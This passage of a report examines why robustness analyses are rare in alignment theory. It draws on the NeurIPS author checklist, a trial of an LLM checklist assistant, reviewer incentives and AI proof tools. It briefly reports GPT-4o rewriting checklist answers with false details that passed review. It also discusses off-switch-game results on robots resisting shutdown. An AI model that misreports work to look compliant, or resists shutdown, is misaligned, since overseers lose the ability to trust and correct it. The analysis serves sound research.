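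A brief note can replace the table if an earlier paper has already tested the assumptions and the new result uses them in the same way. A note is also enough for a purely mathematical result that nobody proposes to apply, as long as the abstract and introduction don't suggest an application. Some participants in Smith and colleagues' study worried that discussing limitations common to most research would waste readers' time, and a robustness section can also waste their time.

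A counterexample often needs only a sentence or two on robustness. Garber and colleagues' file example refutes the claim that always deferring is optimal, and one case is enough for that. A reader might still wonder whether it relies on carefully chosen numbers, so the paper could add, "Always deferring remains suboptimal if every payoff in the example changes by up to 2." The payoffs range from −5 to 5, so the example doesn't depend on exact values. If the paper also claimed that real assistants will often stop deferring, it would need more than a sentence or two, including evidence of how often assistants have information that they can't share.

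## Why such sections seem rare in alignment theory

A referee can ask those seven questions only if a paper has a robustness section, and many papers in alignment theory seem to have none. We should check whether such sections really are rare before looking for causes. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

### Whether anyone has counted

The view that robustness sections are rare in alignment theory is based on impression. A search found no systematic count of them, either in alignment theory or in machine-learning theory generally. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still uncommon for machine-learning researchers to disclose and discuss limitations, but they meant limitations of every kind and gave no figures for theory papers.

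Some papers do weaken their assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed the human's rationality in the same paper that introduced the off-switch game, Nayebi's theorems allow for errors, and Springer and colleagues weakened an assumption in an appendix. These examples don't show how common the practice is, because anyone writing about weakened assumptions will tend to pick papers that weaken them. Relaxing one assumption may be fairly common, while working through all of them is rare.

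The closest thing to a count is a bachelor's thesis by Wielinga (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*. Five people labelled about 80 papers from NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, against the conference's author checklist. The checklist covers whether a paper discusses its limitations, but has no separate question about what happens when an assumption fails. Of the 20 papers also sorted by type, 2 were purely theoretical and 13 mixed theory with experiments. At that rate, finding 100 purely theoretical papers would require going through about 1,000.

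A better count would start with a random sample of papers that prove a theorem about how an AI system behaves. It should draw on conferences, preprints and forums, and include a comparison sample from economic theory. Two readers would grade each paper independently, perhaps on this scale:

| Grade | What the paper does with its most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|
| 0 | States it without comment, or leaves it implicit |
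| 1 | Admits that it may fail |
| 2 | Explains how the conclusion changes if it fails |
| 3 | Backs that explanation with a proof, a counterexample or a breakpoint |

The readers should report how many papers reach each grade, since robustness sections could look common at grade 1 and rare at grade 3. They also can't rely on headings. The language model that Wielinga tested often marked a paper as lacking a discussion of broader impacts because no section had that title, although human readers had found the discussion elsewhere in the paper.

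A hundred papers from each field would give a rough answer. If 20 of the 100 alignment papers reached grade 2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%. If the true rates were 20% in alignment theory and 40% in economics, samples of this size would show a statistically significant difference about 88% of the time.

### The norm in the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS already asks for this information, and it rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS tells authors to point out strong assumptions and "how robust the results are to violations of these assumptions", and to consider how the assumptions might fail in practice and what would follow. Its examples of assumptions include noiseless settings, which would cover a human who never errs. Under a separate item, authors report whether the paper states the full set of assumptions for every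 theoretical result and includes complete proofs. NeurIPS (2022) used almost the same wording, so the norm is at least four years old.

Authors can easily satisfy the checklist without testing any assumption. The request about violated assumptions appears only in the guidance. Authors only have to state whether the paper discusses its limitations, by answering yes, no or not applicable, with an optional sentence or two of explanation. They can truthfully answer yes even if the only limitation the paper mentions is that its experiments are small.

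Many explanations give very little detail. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) states that it discusses limitations "at several points", and *How to Boost Any Loss Function* (2024) refers readers to its discussion section. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, and they answer the question about assumptions and proofs by repeating it as a statement.

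A paper can give a formulaic checklist answer and still be careful. Sun and colleagues propose a way to make a language model safer without making it less capable. A count based on checklist answers would miss the caveats in their main text, where they explain that their theory is a first-order approximation, accurate only for small changes to the model, and that it doesn't guarantee safety or capability overall.

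Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give a more informative answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from the scores of a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer. In the version they study, developers keep retraining the reward model on the language model's outputs. One of their theorems gives a formula for how changing the language model shifts the future reward model and therefore its scores.

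Their checklist answer names strong convexity as the main assumption behind the formula. Strong convexity means that the reward model's training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. In their conclusion, they say that the assumption doesn't hold globally for large neural networks, and they leave the extension to future work. They don't say what happens to the formula when the assumption fails.

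Part of the missing explanation is easy to supply. The formula uses only the curvature of the loss at the low point where the reward model settles. The loss therefore doesn't have to be bowl-shaped everywhere, as long as it curves upwards in every direction at that point and retraining keeps following the same low point. If the loss is flat in some direction there, the formula is undefined. If the low point disappears as the language model changes, the reward model may jump to a different one, and the formula doesn't predict the jump.

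The assumption may even hold in the paper's language-model experiment, which retrains only the last part of the reward model. If that part is a single linear layer and the training penalizes large weights, the loss is strongly convex. Adding a few lines on these points would have made the admission a fragility statement.

### A trial of an AI checklist assistant

In 2024, NeurIPS tested whether a language model could help authors with the checklist. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024) gave GPT-4 each paper with its authors' answers and asked it to comment on each of the 15 questions then in use. Authors volunteered, and only they saw the comments. The assistant received 234 submissions. In the 78 survey responses collected afterwards, more than 70% of authors called it useful, and more than 70% said they would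 revise their paper or their answers. Of the 52 who described problems with it, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

Authors submitted a paper twice in 40 cases. They changed at least one answer in 22 of these and at least one explanation in 39, according to the organisers' summary from NeurIPS (2024). More than half of the changed explanations at least doubled in length. These figures don't show whether anyone examined an assumption more closely. The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of a very long paper, so it could have missed a robustness appendix at the end.

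The organisers then had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the explanations over three rounds without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new explanations were false, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and the assistant accepted them. A conference that used such a tool to enforce the norm on robustness might therefore get more persuasive checklist answers without getting better papers.

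### Page limits, reviewers and credit

Page limits are an obvious possible reason such sections seem rare. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text and appendices of any length, but it tells authors to treat appendices as "optional reading" for reviewers. In its track for evaluations and datasets, a limitations section counts towards the nine pages. Page limits could explain why an author moves a full assumption table to an appendix, but not why a paper contains no robustness analysis at all, since a fragility statement can be as short as the 34 words used for the confident robot.

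There is more evidence that authors fear reviewers. More than half of the participants in Smith and colleagues' study worried that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One said that a paper could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another usually listed three or four, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Several had played down limitations because reviewers value general results.

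NeurIPS says in its checklist that it will instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, and in its guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track it tells reviewers to reward such honesty (NeurIPS, 2026). These instructions don't show how reviewers behave. Organisers could find out by sending some reviewers a paper with its robustness section and others the same paper without it, then comparing the scores. Smith and colleagues recruited most of their 30 participants through Twitter and included only one learning theorist, so their study shows that the fear of being penalized exists in machine learning but not how common it is among alignment theorists.

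Theorists may also get little credit for relaxing assumptions. NeurIPS (2026) makes correctness the main criterion for theory papers. Reviewers also look for new frameworks, progress on known problems and new techniques, and they weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". The criteria for theory papers don't cover what happens when an assumption fails. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to object to a standard assumption, and they could accept the equal weighting in the power-seeking theorems for that reason.

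An author could instead submit a failed relaxation under the category for negative results, but the result then has to be surprising. NeurIPS's example of an unsurprising result is a proof that a linear classifier can't separate a nonlinear boundary, which is correct and important but already expected. A reviewer might also be unsurprised by a proof that a robot stops asking a human who makes mistakes, although few people would guess that an error rate of 1.2% is enough.

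The shortage may also sustain itself. Several of Smith and colleagues' participants said that junior researchers can take years to learn to recognize limitations, partly because so few published papers discuss them. Advisors had told two participants that they listed too many limitations. The neglect of limitations extends beyond machine learning, since Smith and colleagues cite a study which found that only one of the 25 most-cited scientific journals encouraged authors to discuss them.

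### A small field, forums and missing systems

If few people work on alignment theory, papers that test other people's assumptions will be slow to appear. Neth's paper and the one by Garber and colleagues came nine years after the off-switch paper. But Wängberg and colleagues took only about a year, and economists, who are far more numerous, took eleven years to replace Krugman's formulas. A shortage of researchers would also explain a lack of follow-up papers better than it would explain why the original paper lacks such a section.

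Some alignment theory appears on blogs and forums, where authors don't have to complete a conference checklist. Readers there can do some of a referee's work, as Elstner and others did when discussing the power-seeking theorems online, and authors can amend a post years later, as Turner did. But someone who reads only the conference paper may never see these corrections. Comparing grades for forum posts and conference papers in the count proposed above could show whether the place of publication matters.

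There are no advanced systems to test, so it is hard to judge which violations are likely and how large they will be. Researchers can still find a breakpoint, since the 1.2% for the confident robot came from algebra alone.

The mathematics is harder for some assumptions than for others. Finding the breakpoint for a fixed error rate takes a few lines, while extending Gauthier and colleagues' results to every shape of loss could be a research project. An author may therefore have to mark some rows of an assumption table as unknown, but can still write the table.

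### When a simple model needs no relaxing

Some authors could fairly reply that their paper doesn't need a robustness section because it claims only that something is possible, and one case is enough to show that. The off-switch game, for example, shows that a robot *can* have a reason to let a human switch it off. Alice's mistakes don't threaten that claim, because it only has to hold under one set of assumptions. They do threaten the stronger claim that robots unsure of our preferences *will* accept being switched off. The defence therefore doesn't cover a paper that recommends a design.

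Authors can also leave it to later papers to relax their assumptions, as economists often do. But the original authors already know which step of the proof uses each assumption, while a later critic has to work this out, and until the critic publishes, readers have only the original paper to rely on. Krakovna and Kramar took a sensible middle course by ending their paper with a list of the assumptions they wanted others to relax.

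One of Smith and colleagues' participants compared speculation about untested limitations to health warnings that survive for decades although nobody has tested them, and feared that it could discourage useful research. This is a good reason to avoid vague warnings, but a breakpoint isn't speculative. Reporting one shows later researchers how far they can rely on the result and where it fails.

Turner's criticism of his own work suggests a harsher objection, that measuring a theorem's sensitivity to other assumptions may be a waste of time if the theorem describes the wrong kind of agent. An author can reduce that risk by starting with the assumption most likely to be badly wrong, even if it is needed only when someone applies the theorem to real systems.

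### What AI proof tools make cheaper

AI systems can already do some of the work of replacing assumptions and rechecking proofs. In *AutoAssumption* (2026), a language model splits an algorithm into assumptions, and the proof assistant Lean checks each proof against a formal statement of the problem. Searching over the assumptions then leads to new practical algorithms for machine-learning systems, such as ones that decide what to remove from memory. The paper is therefore only indirect evidence about alignment theory, but similar tools should help with the more mechanical parts of a robustness section.

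The limitations listed in *AutoAssumption* would also affect an alignment theorist. As with any proof in Lean, a person still has to check what the formal statement means. The system also can't prove anything about how training unfolds or how good a language model's answers are, because these depend on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands. A theorem about trained AI systems has to rely on some assumption about training, which a proof tool can't show to be true or false.

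The language model also chooses how to divide an algorithm into assumptions, and may leave some of them implicit. A second run could produce a different list, and *AutoAssumption* does not measure how much the lists vary. If the list omits an assumption, such as the off-switch game's assumption that asking the human carries no penalty, the search cannot weaken it. An author could run the tool several times and combine the lists, but would still need to check the combined list against the payoff table.

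Searching for counterexamples sometimes took little work even without AI. Garber and colleagues' example about deleting files has only four payoffs. If each is either 1 or −1, there are 16 possible payoff tables, few enough to check by hand. Always asking is optimal in only 4 of them, the ones where it makes no difference which code the robot wrote. In the other 12, the robot does better by running or discarding one kind of code without asking.

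A short program could also check all 14,641 tables with whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5. But someone first has to think of giving the robot information that the human lacks, and to see why that relaxation matters more than changing the shape of the robot's beliefs. That choice depends on what future assistants are likely to know and what they will be able to explain to their users, which can't be learned from a proof or a list of counterexamples.

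Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to write a token section. An author could have an AI system generate dozens of relaxations of a theorem's assumptions, then report only the ten that leave the theorem intact. The rewritten checklist answers at NeurIPS show how easily a model can produce text that looks compliant.

Repeating the proposed count every year would help show whether such sections have been rare mainly because they take a lot of work. If so, the share of papers that report a proof, a counterexample or a breakpoint should rise as these tools spread. If the share stays flat, fear of reviewers and lack of credit become more likely explanations.
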